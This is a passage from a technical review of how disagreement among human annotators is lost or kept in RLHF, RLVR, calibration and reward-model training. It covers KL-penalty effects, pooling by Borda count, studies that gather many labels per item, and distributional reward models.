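| Agreement with a randomly drawn annotator | 0.2 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| Bradley-Terry model fitted to all labels | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| Match with the majority key | 1 | 73% | 88% | over 99.99% |

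At β = 1, training a model against a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to every label reproduces the split in the labels exactly. At β = 0.1, training against the same reward model turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, which removes most of the disagreement that the reward model had captured.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make a similar point with a 51–49 split. Without a penalty, a model that maximises the learned reward always gives the majority's answer. They show that, with the usual penalty, the model's answers match the reward model's shares when β is 1 and the reference model gives all responses equal probability, which no real language model does.

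They call the extreme case preference collapse and attribute it to a lopsided reference model rather than a small β. Suppose the reference model gives A only 1% and B 99%. At β = 1 the odds of A are 1.5 × 1/99, so the trained model answers A about 1.5% of the time, although most annotators prefer it. This kind of collapse can suppress a majority view as easily as a minority one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for the amplification of majority views, which the table shows as β falls.

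To see whether reference models are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from two small language models and compared the probabilities within each pair. One response was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much less extreme. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of each successive word or word fragment, and so shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. But these are probabilities of exact wordings, and there are many ways to word an opinion, so a tiny probability for one wording reveals little about how often a model expresses that opinion.

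They propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which directly rewards variety in the model's responses. In theory, the model then matches the reward model's shares, which they want only for prompts with no single correct answer. In practice, the bonus also encourages gibberish, which makes up almost all possible strings of words. One of their models stopped producing natural text, so they restricted the bonus to responses that were reasonably probable under the reference model.

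### When many responses pass the same check

In RLVR, if the key for a contested question is A, a response can pass the automatic check with any argument that reaches A. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that expected reward then doesn't depend on which passing responses the model gives. A model that always repeats one passing response earns the same perfect score as one that uses a hundred different arguments for A.

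*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) claims that without an entropy bonus, every optimal solution puts all its probability on a single response. This is true only if exactly one response passes. The proof shows only that at least one optimal solution has this form.

A KL penalty breaks the tie. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the original model with all failing responses removed and the rest kept in their original proportions. In the example, every argument for B would disappear, but the arguments for A would stay as varied as before. Even under these ideal conditions, then, a one-sided key makes the model one-sided, though not necessarily repetitive.

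Dymetman also derives how the pass rate after training depends on β and the original pass rate. To make 90% of responses pass, β has to be about 0.23 if 10% passed originally, and about 0.45 if half did. A developer who uses one β for a whole training set will therefore get different pass rates on questions where the model's original pass rates differed.

Real models may not be able to reach the ideal solution. Spreading probability over all passing responses in the right proportions requires coordinating choices throughout a text, whereas memorising one passing response is easy. Dymetman argues that with a small β, a limited model will memorise one response. In a toy example, a model produces three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. Nine sequences pass, but the model's choice of last symbol can depend only on the middle one. At β = 0.1, the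 model puts 97% of its probability on the sequence 000.

Large language models don't share that model's handicap, because they can look back over everything they have written. But Dymetman reports that collapse also occurred at small β when the model could see both earlier symbols and so could represent the ideal solution. The early steps of training led it away from that solution. He presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. It is best read as a reason to expect some loss of variety in RLVR, though the amount has to be measured by experiment.

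### Rewarding a forecast

A developer can avoid the pull towards certainty by asking the model for a number instead of a choice. Suppose the model states s, the share of annotators it expects to answer A. The developer draws an annotator at random, sets o to 1 if that person answers A and to 0 otherwise, and pays 1 − (s − o)². The squared error in this formula is called the Brier score. The average reward is

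1 − 0.6(1 − s)² − 0.4s² = 0.76 − (s − 0.6)²

The average reward is highest when s is exactly 0.6. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster gets the best average result by reporting its true estimate. The square is essential, because if the reward were 1 − |s − o|, the average would be 0.4 + 0.2s, and the model would do best by forecasting 100%.

A proper scoring rule still depends on the labels. With a majority key, o is always 1, so the best forecast is again 100%.

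The same problem affects attempts to make RLVR models less overconfident. Ma and colleagues found that RLVR training on mathematics problems raised one model's average confidence in its answers from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and increased its overconfidence. They describe an earlier method, RLCR, that adds to the usual reward a Brier score for the model's confidence that its own answer is correct. This suits mathematics, but on the 60–40 question, a model that has learned to answer A from a majority key would earn the most reward by reporting 100% confidence, which accurately predicts the key but poorly describes what people think.

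### Confidence in the majority answer

A model is well calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. On disputed items, researchers have often counted an answer as correct when it matches the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that this penalises a model for accurately reporting how annotators divide. Suppose annotators split 60–40 on each of a hundred questions. A model that always gives the more popular answer with 60% confidence matches the majority label every time, so its accuracy is 100% and the standard measure records a calibration error of 40 percentage points.

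The test used a dataset in which 100 people judged how each pair of sentences was logically related, with pairs chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. It compared RoBERTa, a trained language model, with an "oracle" that reported the actual share of the 100 judgments that each answer received. It also included temperature scaling, a common correction that makes a trained model less confident in all its predictions.

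| Model | Calibration error against the majority label | Average distance from the human shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa with temperature scaling | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The oracle scores worst of the three on the usual measure. Temperature scaling almost eliminated RoBERTa's calibration error but brought its predictions only slightly closer to the human shares. Baan and colleagues recommend measuring the distance from the human shares item by item, which again requires many labels.

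Confidence in the majority answer can still be useful for predicting how annotators will label a question, even though it isn't the probability that the answer is true. On the 60–40 question with 25 annotators, there is an 85% chance that the majority label will be A and a 60% chance that a single annotator will choose A, but neither figure is the probability that A is true.

### Groups hidden in pooled preferences

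With more than two responses, the result of pooling everyone's preferences can be surprising. Suppose A is a confident yes, B is a confident no, and C sets out the case for each. Annotators fall into three groups, but the data doesn't record who belongs to which:

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | A | C | B |
| 35% | B | C | A |
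| 25% | C | B | A |

A is the most common first choice, so a key that recorded people's favourites would contain A. But in pairwise comparisons among 100 such people, 40 prefer A to B and 40 prefer A to C, which gives A a total of 80. B totals 95, because 60 prefer it to A and 35 prefer it to C. C totals 125, because 60 prefer it to A and 65 prefer it to B. This scoring method, a long-established voting rule called the Borda count, ranks C first and A last.

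*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any reward to any response. Real preference data violates all three to some extent, so actual rankings may differ.

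In this example, pooling favours the response that most people find acceptable. It works less well when a minority has far more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the extra information and 20% gain 50, including it raises the average benefit by 9.2 units. But 80% of users prefer the response without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

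Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank responses by their average benefit using only data on who preferred what, because a choice doesn't reveal how much the person cared. Pooling people's choices does give the right order when the hidden differences between people add the same kind of random variation to every response. This assumption describes carelessness reasonably well but describes a conflict between two groups poorly.

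The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. Suppose the earlier 60–40 split between A and B includes a third response, D, that everyone thinks is worst. If all 100 people answer honestly, A scores 160 and B scores 140. If the 40 who prefer B falsely rank A below D, A's score drops to 120 and B wins.

Halpern and colleagues propose replacing the single reward model with a small set of them, weighted so that the share preferring A to B matches the share of annotators who do. This preserves the 60–40 split without identifying the annotators, but it can't show which groups are behind the split. If 60% choose A on each of two questions, the anonymous comparisons are the same whether 60 people in every 100 chose A both times or only 20 did.

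### Responses that contain more than one view

These results all concern how a model divides its probability among responses, regardless of content. They predict that a model will give mostly the same response each time much more directly than they predict that the response will be one-sided. For example, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the three groups above gives the highest reward to C, the response that describes both sides. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that assigns all three responses equal probability, the trained model would choose C about 98% of the time, through the same process that turned a 60–40 split into a nearly constant A.

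That can happen only if a response like C is available. A multiple-choice format that accepts only "A" or "B" excludes it, and so does a reference model that gives it zero probability. The optimum multiplies the reference probability by a function of the reward, so a probability of zero stays at zero however much annotators would have liked the response.

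## Repeated labelling studies and classifiers trained on the spread of labels

Keeping the spread of labels is worth the effort only if it reflects real disagreement. When five annotators split three to two, the two might have made mistakes. In that case, a hundred annotators would mostly agree, and an answer key based on the majority label would lose very little information. Several teams have checked this by asking many more people to label the same items, or by asking the same people again.

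### Whether the splits persist

Much of this work uses natural language inference, a task in which annotators treat one sentence as true and decide whether a second must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). Few people have a moral or political stake in the answers, so the task is a hard test for the view that disagreement among annotators is more than noise.

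In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and had 50 online workers rate each pair, using a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true. Removing unreliable workers and four pairs with too few ratings left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

"Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences" tested whether disagreement about a sentence pair was noise around one true answer, in which case the ratings would form a single bell curve. The study set aside ten ratings for each pair, fitted both a single curve and a model that could use several curves to the rest, and checked which better predicted the ten. Where extra curves made a difference, they usually improved the predictions. Most pairs needed only one curve, so people largely agreed on them, but about 20%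 had a substantial second cluster of ratings. The answer for one of these pairs depended on whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree because a single sentence gives them too little context. They made new pairs by swapping one word in a Wikipedia sentence for a related word, and showed workers the two words alone, the sentences, or a whole paragraph. More context produced more disagreement, with the variance of the ratings rising from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain some of the rise, but it should scatter the ratings rather than group them into clusters. The evidence for separate clusters also rose between words and sentences, though not between sentences and paragraphs.

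People who make the same mistake also form a cluster, so a second cluster doesn't prove that both readings are defensible. The researchers removed 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's. This sensibly guards against random clicking, but it could also exclude someone with an unusual, coherent reading.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, went further and collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. The result, ChaosNLI, is the dataset that Baan and colleagues used in their calibration test. From two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, Nie and colleagues took only items on which three of the original five annotators had agreed. Two of those items turned out very differently:

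| First sentence | Second sentence | Original five labels | New hundred labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute attached as the sun rises | The person is falling to safety with the parachute | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | The woman is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |

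The two items had identical original votes, but one divides people and the other hardly does. The most popular label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items, so a key built from five votes often fails to record even the majority view on disputed items. Disputed items are a minority, however, and the changes affect only about 4% and 5% of the two full sets from which the researchers drew them.

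ChaosNLI also gives some idea of how much carelessness remains after strict screening. About 40% of would-be annotators failed an entry test of five easy items. Those who passed were regularly given hidden test items on which over 95% of earlier annotators had agreed, and the system blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%. Accuracy on these items settled at around 92%. The seven people who thought the woman must be listening to music could all have made careless mistakes, but an error rate of about 8% is too low to produce a 50–50 split.

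The spread is also reproducible. Nie and colleagues recruited another hundred annotators for 200 items from each dataset and compared the two groups' label distributions using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The average distance was 0.06 on SNLI and 0.07 on MNLI.

Models trained on the original single labels did far worse than this. The best of nine scored 0.22 on SNLI. On MNLI the best scored 0.31, slightly worse than always giving each label a probability of one third. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski got a similar result with BERT, an earlier language model. They noticed that its confidence depended mostly on which dataset it had learned from, rather than on whether people disagreed about the item. Neither team trained a matching model on label shares, so these results don't show how much of the gap the single key caused.

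Items on which people disagree raise a problem for benchmarks. In Nie and colleagues' tests, model accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Once models have solved the easy items, a developer who keeps trying to raise the score is largely training a model to guess which label won a close vote among annotators.

### Errors and defensible answers

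A hundred labels can show that people reliably disagree about a sentence, but not that each side has a good reason. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore asked annotators for their reasons in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators labelled 500 MNLI items, which came from ChaosNLI according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), and explained every label they gave. Two months later, the same four people each judged all 1,933 pooled explanations blind, giving 7,732 judgments in total.

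If an annotator rejects their own earlier explanation in the second round, the label was probably a mistake. If someone who chose a different label accepts the explanation, the item probably supports both labels. In one item, the first sentence is "yeah i can believe that" and the second is "I agree with what you said." Two annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral. Either label is easy to defend, since "I can believe that" can express agreement or a lack of surprise.

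Four people are far too few to estimate how common each reading is, and they could all approve the same bad argument. The method is best at catching individual slips. On this evidence, machines can't yet replace people in the second round. GPT-4 was better at finding errors than the other automatic methods Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried, but worse than people.

Questions about chatbot safety involve values closer to those in moral and political disputes. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presented safety ratings from a large, demographically varied group of people. One part contains 990 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, reports that part as having 173 raters in the United States and India, with an average of 72 responses per question. In the other part, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations.

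Panels this large give much better estimates than a panel of five. If a population splits 60–40 on a response, a random sample of 123 people has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. But DICES raters are not a random sample of either country, and comparing older Indian women with younger American men, for example, uses only a fraction of them.

The question raters answer also limits what we can learn from their ratings. In one conversation, the chatbot tells a user, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters decide whether the response is unsafe for any reason, including violence, bias and misinformation, so two people who answer "yes" may be objecting to different things. DICES is therefore strong evidence of how a varied group answers, but weaker evidence of their reasons.

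### Ways to train on the spread

The simplest method keeps an ordinary classifier and changes its target from one label to the label distribution. If a share q of annotators gave each label and the model gives it probability p, the loss for the item is

−Σ q ln p, summed over the possible labels

This is the same cross-entropy as before, extended to any number of labels. Some developers keep the majority label as the main target and add the distribution of labels as a second target. Xu and Jurgens describe work by Fornaciari and colleagues that does this to stop a model from becoming overconfident on ambiguous texts.

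A label distribution doesn't record who gave which label. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran preserve that information by giving each annotator a separate output. A shared language model first turns the text into a list of numbers. A small output layer for each annotator then turns those numbers into a prediction of that person's label. The loss for an item is

−Σ ln p(label that annotator j gave), summed over the annotators who labelled it

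Take the post that three annotators called hateful and two did not, and suppose the model makes these predictions:

| Annotator | Label given | Predicted probability of "hateful" | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | hateful | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 2 | hateful | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 3 | hateful | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 4 | not hateful | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 5 | not hateful | 0.2 | 0.22 |

The total loss is 1.42, or 0.28 per annotator. A model with only one output would have a loss of at least 0.67 per annotator, which it reaches by predicting 0.6 for everyone. Training adjusts each output towards its own annotator's label, so annotator 3's output moves up and annotator 4's moves down. All five adjustments also change the shared language model, which learns features of the text that help predict people's labels in general.

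Developers can still get a single answer from this model by taking the majority of the five predictions, which here is "hateful". They can also average the probabilities, which gives 0.56, or use the spread of the predictions as a warning that people are likely to disagree.

A separate output for each person becomes impractical when thousands of people label a few texts each, because each output is trained only on its own annotator's labels. Annotator embeddings solve this by giving each person a short list of numbers, which the model learns during training. One shared predictor then combines the numbers for the text with the numbers for the person. In a toy version, the text has one number for profanity, the person has one for sensitivity to it, and the log odds of a "hateful" label are the product of the two. If a post scores 2 for profanity, the model predicts an 88% chance that an annotator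 with a sensitivity of 1 will call it hateful, and a 27% chance for an annotator with a sensitivity of −0.5. People with similar labelling habits get similar numbers, so the model can use what it learned from one to predict the other.

In 2022, Gordon, Lam and colleagues proposed jury learning, which has the user of a classifier choose explicitly whose judgments it follows. The user specifies a jury, for example twelve people with a certain mix of backgrounds. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset and predicts how each would label the text. It bases each prediction on information about the text, the individual and the person's demographic groups, then combines the predicted votes.

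Suppose the system predicts that 30% of one group and 80% of another would call a post hateful. A jury with nine members from the first group and three from the second would cast an average of 5.1 votes out of 12 for "hateful". If the user instead picks three from the first group and nine from the second, the average is 8.1, and the verdict will usually change. When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to build their own juries, their choices changed 14% of classification outcomes.

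Jury learning still produces a single verdict, and users can pick jurors who are likely to give the verdict they want. Its advantage over an ordinary majority-vote answer key is that the choice of jurors is visible and reversible. With a majority-vote key, the jury has already been set by who happened to accept the labelling job.

### Comparisons with majority-label training

In an early comparison from image recognition, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 human judgments for each of 10,000 small photographs in a standard test set, and called the result CIFAR-10H. They trained networks on the shares of those judgments and compared them with networks trained on the usual single labels. Training on the shares improved performance on images from other datasets and made the networks harder to fool with deliberately altered images. A blurred photograph of a cat may look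 somewhat like a dog, but it still has a correct label, so the study supports recording uncertainty about facts and doesn't show how a network would handle two opposed values.

Davani and colleagues tested their method on more subjective material, using seven yes-or-no tasks, one about hate speech and six about emotions. It predicted the majority label at least as well as a model trained only on majority labels, and its uncertainty matched annotators' disagreement better than that of conventional methods. This weakens the claim that builders must give up accuracy on the majority answer to preserve disagreement. A builder who needs a single output can keep every label through training and aggregate at the end.

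Training a model is expensive, so Muscato, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing All Sides*, asked whether instructions in a prompt could replace it. They cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned on the share of annotators who chose each label outperformed models fine-tuned on majority labels. They tested four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with different prompts and no further training. Some prompts asked for a classification, while others described the task as subjective and told the model to consider different perspectives. The models had to answer with one overall label, a separate label for each annotator, or percentages.

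The instruction to consider several perspectives brought the models closer to the human shares on all five datasets, but the best answer format varied by dataset. On the three English datasets, asking for one label and reading off the model's probability for it worked better than asking for the percentages directly. On Arabic posts about sexism and Italian posts about irony, the more detailed formats did better. So researchers can sometimes recover a useful spread from a single-answer format if they can see the probabilities behind the answer, which an ordinary chatbot user can't.

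Muscato and colleagues report the best of many combinations of model, prompt and examples for each dataset, so some of those results probably benefited from luck. The prompt also influences whose perspectives count. The prompt for hate speech about Brexit mentions Muslim immigrants, which makes sense given the targets of the posts but is still the researchers' choice.

In these studies, training or prompting a system with more than one view usually helps it reproduce human disagreement. But the systems all give labels or probabilities, so the results show little about whether a single response is one-sided.

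### A competition to predict disagreement

Researchers compare methods in a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements. The first, in 2021, combined language and image tasks, most of which were not subjective. The second, in 2023, focused on offensive and abusive language. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third, for which 15 teams submitted predictions. It used four datasets, covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference. The inference data came from the first round of VariErr.

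Each team could attempt two tasks: predicting the label distribution for each item and predicting the label that each named annotator had given.

The organisers dropped cross-entropy partly because earlier research had found that it behaves counterintuitively. Under cross-entropy, a perfect prediction scores 0 on a unanimous item but 0.67 on a 60–40 item. The organisers replaced it with distances for which a perfect prediction always scores 0. For irony and inference they used Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. Predicting 70–30 when the annotators split 60–40 gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

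Manhattan distance is unsuitable for graded scales because it ignores how far a wrong rating is from the right one. If every annotator rates a reply 2 out of 6 for sarcasm, a system that predicts all 3s has the same Manhattan distance from the truth as one that predicts all 6s. For sarcasm and paraphrase, the organisers therefore used Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of predicted ratings that would have to move to match the annotators' ratings by how far they would have to move. By this measure, the system that predicts all 3s has a distance of 1, and the system that predicts all 6s has a distance of 4.

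The measure for individual annotators was the share of labels that a system got wrong or, on graded scales, the average size of the error divided by the length of the scale. The table, where lower scores are better, compares two of the leading systems with a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label.

| Dataset | Annotators | Most frequent label | Opt-ICL | twinhter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
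| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.228 |
| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

Opt-ICL, by Sorensen and Choi, came first overall in both tasks. It is a large language model trained on more than 40 datasets with high disagreement and then fine-tuned on each competition dataset. To predict a person's label, it puts as many of that person's earlier labels as possible into the prompt, followed by the new text. It combines these individual predictions into a distribution. All three top systems built their distributions this way, which suggests that modelling people one at a time is a good way to predict how a group will divide.

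On irony, Opt-ICL got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that ignored both the text and the annotator, and no other team significantly beat that baseline. Systems did much better on paraphrase and inference, where the same four people had labelled every item. They had also written explanations, which the leading systems used. Most datasets have no such explanations, so the low error rates in the last two rows are a poor guide to what developers could achieve with ordinary labels.

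Predicting the distribution of irony labels was easier. A baseline that always predicted the most frequent distribution had an average distance of 0.518. Opt-ICL reduced this to 0.422, and most of the systems entered beat the baseline. A system can estimate that about a third of people will find a reply ironic without being able to predict each person's label.

Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, but a deployed system has to make predictions for people who didn't. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by separating the annotators who supply training labels from the users on whom researchers test the model. Researchers can give the model a user's demographic traits, a few of the user's own labels, or both. Without either, it can't personalise its predictions.

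### Whose labels are hard to predict

People with unusual views have the most to lose from a majority key, and the methods meant to help them are also least accurate at predicting their labels. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and measured how the error for each annotator varied with how often that person disagreed with others and how many texts the person had labelled.

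The researchers used squared error divided by the square of the scale's length. This error rose by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation by which an annotator disagreed more than average. On a scale from 0 to 100, that would turn a typical error of 30 points into one of about 34. The number of texts a person had labelled made no significant difference, though the researchers had expected one.

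One explanation is that the algorithms learn what most people think and apply it too readily to dissenters. Another is that some frequent dissenters clicked at random, in which case no algorithm could predict their labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues assume the original dataset builders removed invalid labels, so their study can't separate these explanations. A second round like VariErr's could help.

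They also suggest that dataset builders who want high model performance should focus on guidelines that increase agreement. This would be a strange remedy for contested questions, because detailed guidelines can raise agreement by telling annotators which view to apply, as Röttger and colleagues showed. An algorithm would then make fewer errors because there was less disagreement to predict.

### The limits of demographics

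The evidence that age, gender or nationality explains most disagreement is weak. If it did, developers could serve strangers by asking them a few demographic questions. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues in which explicitly modelling annotators' demographic groups brought little benefit. The study's title, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another find a joke offensive. The groups differ, but guessing a person's answer from their group would be right only 55% of the time.

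Results from the 2025 competition seemed to conflict on whether annotators' demographics improve a model. Sorensen and Choi found that demographics had a negligible effect on Opt-ICL, while examples of a person's earlier labels produced large gains. The McMaster team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its smaller model. The twinhter team benefited more from information about annotators when a dataset had few annotators.

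A second study by Orlikowski and colleagues, from 2025, could reconcile these findings. Fine-tuning large language models with demographic information improved their predictions, but mainly because the models used it to recognise individuals. If only one annotator in a dataset is a 52-year-old Portuguese woman with a doctorate, her demographic profile identifies her. The model learns her habits, and its predictions will be of little use for another woman with the same profile. This would also explain why the benefit is larger when there are fewer annotators, since more of them will have a unique profile. If every test annotator in a competition also appears in the training data, the results can't show whether a model has learned about groups or is recognising individuals.

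Demographics still matter for some tasks. Xu and Jurgens cite studies linking political and racial attitudes to judgments of toxicity, including judgments of African American English. They also cite a study in which moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. Demographic traits don't consistently explain differences between annotators on tasks such as rating the similarity of two words.

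### Language models as substitute annotators

A good label distribution may need a hundred people per item, which is a reason to try language models instead. In *PERSEVAL*, Lo and colleagues tried prompts such as "You are a person from Generation X." The prompted models generally did worse than a smaller model trained on annotators' labels, but the comparison favours the smaller model because only it was trained on the task.

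In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) returned to natural language inference. They gave language models the same instructions as human annotators and treated each answer as if it came from a separate participant. To vary the answers, they changed the randomness settings, used models of different sizes from one family, or pooled answers from unrelated models.

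Groups of models could produce label distributions similar to those of people, but the models also made idiosyncratic judgments, and their patterns of disagreement differed from people's. Their explanations were longer than people's and much less varied in style. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that models can help generate diverse annotations but shouldn't simply replace human annotators.

Similar distributions can conceal these differences. Suppose people split 60–40 over an item because "I can believe that" has two meanings, and ten models split six to four because four of them handle the word "can" oddly. The distributions match, but only the first contains information about how people read. Researchers would discover the difference only by examining the explanations or by finding other items on which the same oddity splits the models but not people.

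Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Xu and Jurgens cite one 2026 study in which step-by-step reasoning improved models' predictions of human disagreement, and another in which long reasoning mostly determined the final answer without making the probabilities of the alternatives more accurate.

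## Preference data and the reward models trained on it

In RLHF, annotators choose between whole responses, so they can disagree about length, tone or layout as well as the answer. If a developer records the majority's preference for a longer response, the language model may learn to write at length, but it learns to take a side only if the two responses took different sides.

### What annotators disagree about

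*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines two datasets built mainly from real users' requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four annotators compared each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in scores. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

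The public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the items with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations for both datasets and released them.

To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then categorised 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well (kappa was just under 0.6). A pair can belong to several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

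| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underspecified request, which the responses interpret differently | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity of the explanation | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the system is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
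| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Most of this disagreement is about style or unclear requests. In one typical pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. No category is specifically for moral or political disagreement. The closest are safety and the two about refusals. For example, one response says that physically disciplining a pet is never acceptable, and the other lists acceptable ways to do it. Even with no overlap, these three categories would account for only 41% of the divided pairs in MultiPref, or about 16% of all its pairs, and about 1% of all pairs in HelpSteer2.

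The 39% and 24% rates therefore don't measure moral or political conflict. Annotators might well disagree more often over responses about abortion than over responses about necklaces, but these datasets contain too few moral or political questions to tell.

### How reward models score divided pairs

In theory, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on every label should learn a small gap in reward between two responses when people disagree about which is better, and a large gap when they agree. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, using aggregated labels for some and all the labels for others. They then tested each model on 500 unseen pairs.

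One type of reward model predicted HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5. After training on aggregated scores, it scored the two responses in a pair nearly as far apart when annotators were divided as when they agreed on the better one. The average gap was 1.57 points when they agreed and 1.22 when they were divided, rising to 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. On pairs that most annotators considered a tie, it was 0.86.

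Training on all the labels narrowed the gap between the reward models' scores for the two responses in every kind of pair. The average gap fell from 1.57 to 0.68 points on agreed pairs and from 0.86 to 0.34 on ties. But the models still scored divided pairs much like agreed ones.

This is consistent with the theory, which assumes that the model can recognise which pairs will divide people. A reward model may instead learn that annotators on average prefer detailed responses, and then score every detailed response highly. A language model trained on those scores would get almost as much reward for pleasing a narrow majority as for pleasing everyone. If the majority prefers detail, this training makes the language model's responses more uniform in style, but not necessarily more one-sided.

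### Rewards with a spread

A single score, like an average rating, doesn't show how much opinions vary. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a distribution of rewards for each response. In their main version, this distribution is a bell curve, and the model predicts its mean and variance. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed a similar model, but it ignored ties and treated slight and strong preferences alike.

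To connect the curves to annotators' labels, the new version looks at the difference between the two rewards. A difference under 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Suppose both responses have the same mean and their rewards vary independently. The standard deviation of each reward then determines which labels the model predicts:

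| Standard deviation of each reward | Tie | Slight preference, each way | Significant preference, each way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 92% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 28% | 22% | 14% |

An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a gap of zero. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares resemble the annotators' labels. Annotators tend to judge similar responses similarly, so the method also allows the two rewards to be correlated during training. A second version, available only for HelpSteer2, directly predicts how many annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5.

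The researchers tested whether these models could identify divided pairs, using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher "divided" score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a smaller gap between the two rewards as a sign of division.

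| Reward model | AUROC on MultiPref | AUROC on HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier version | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new version | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicted scores from 1 to 5 | not applicable | 0.648 |

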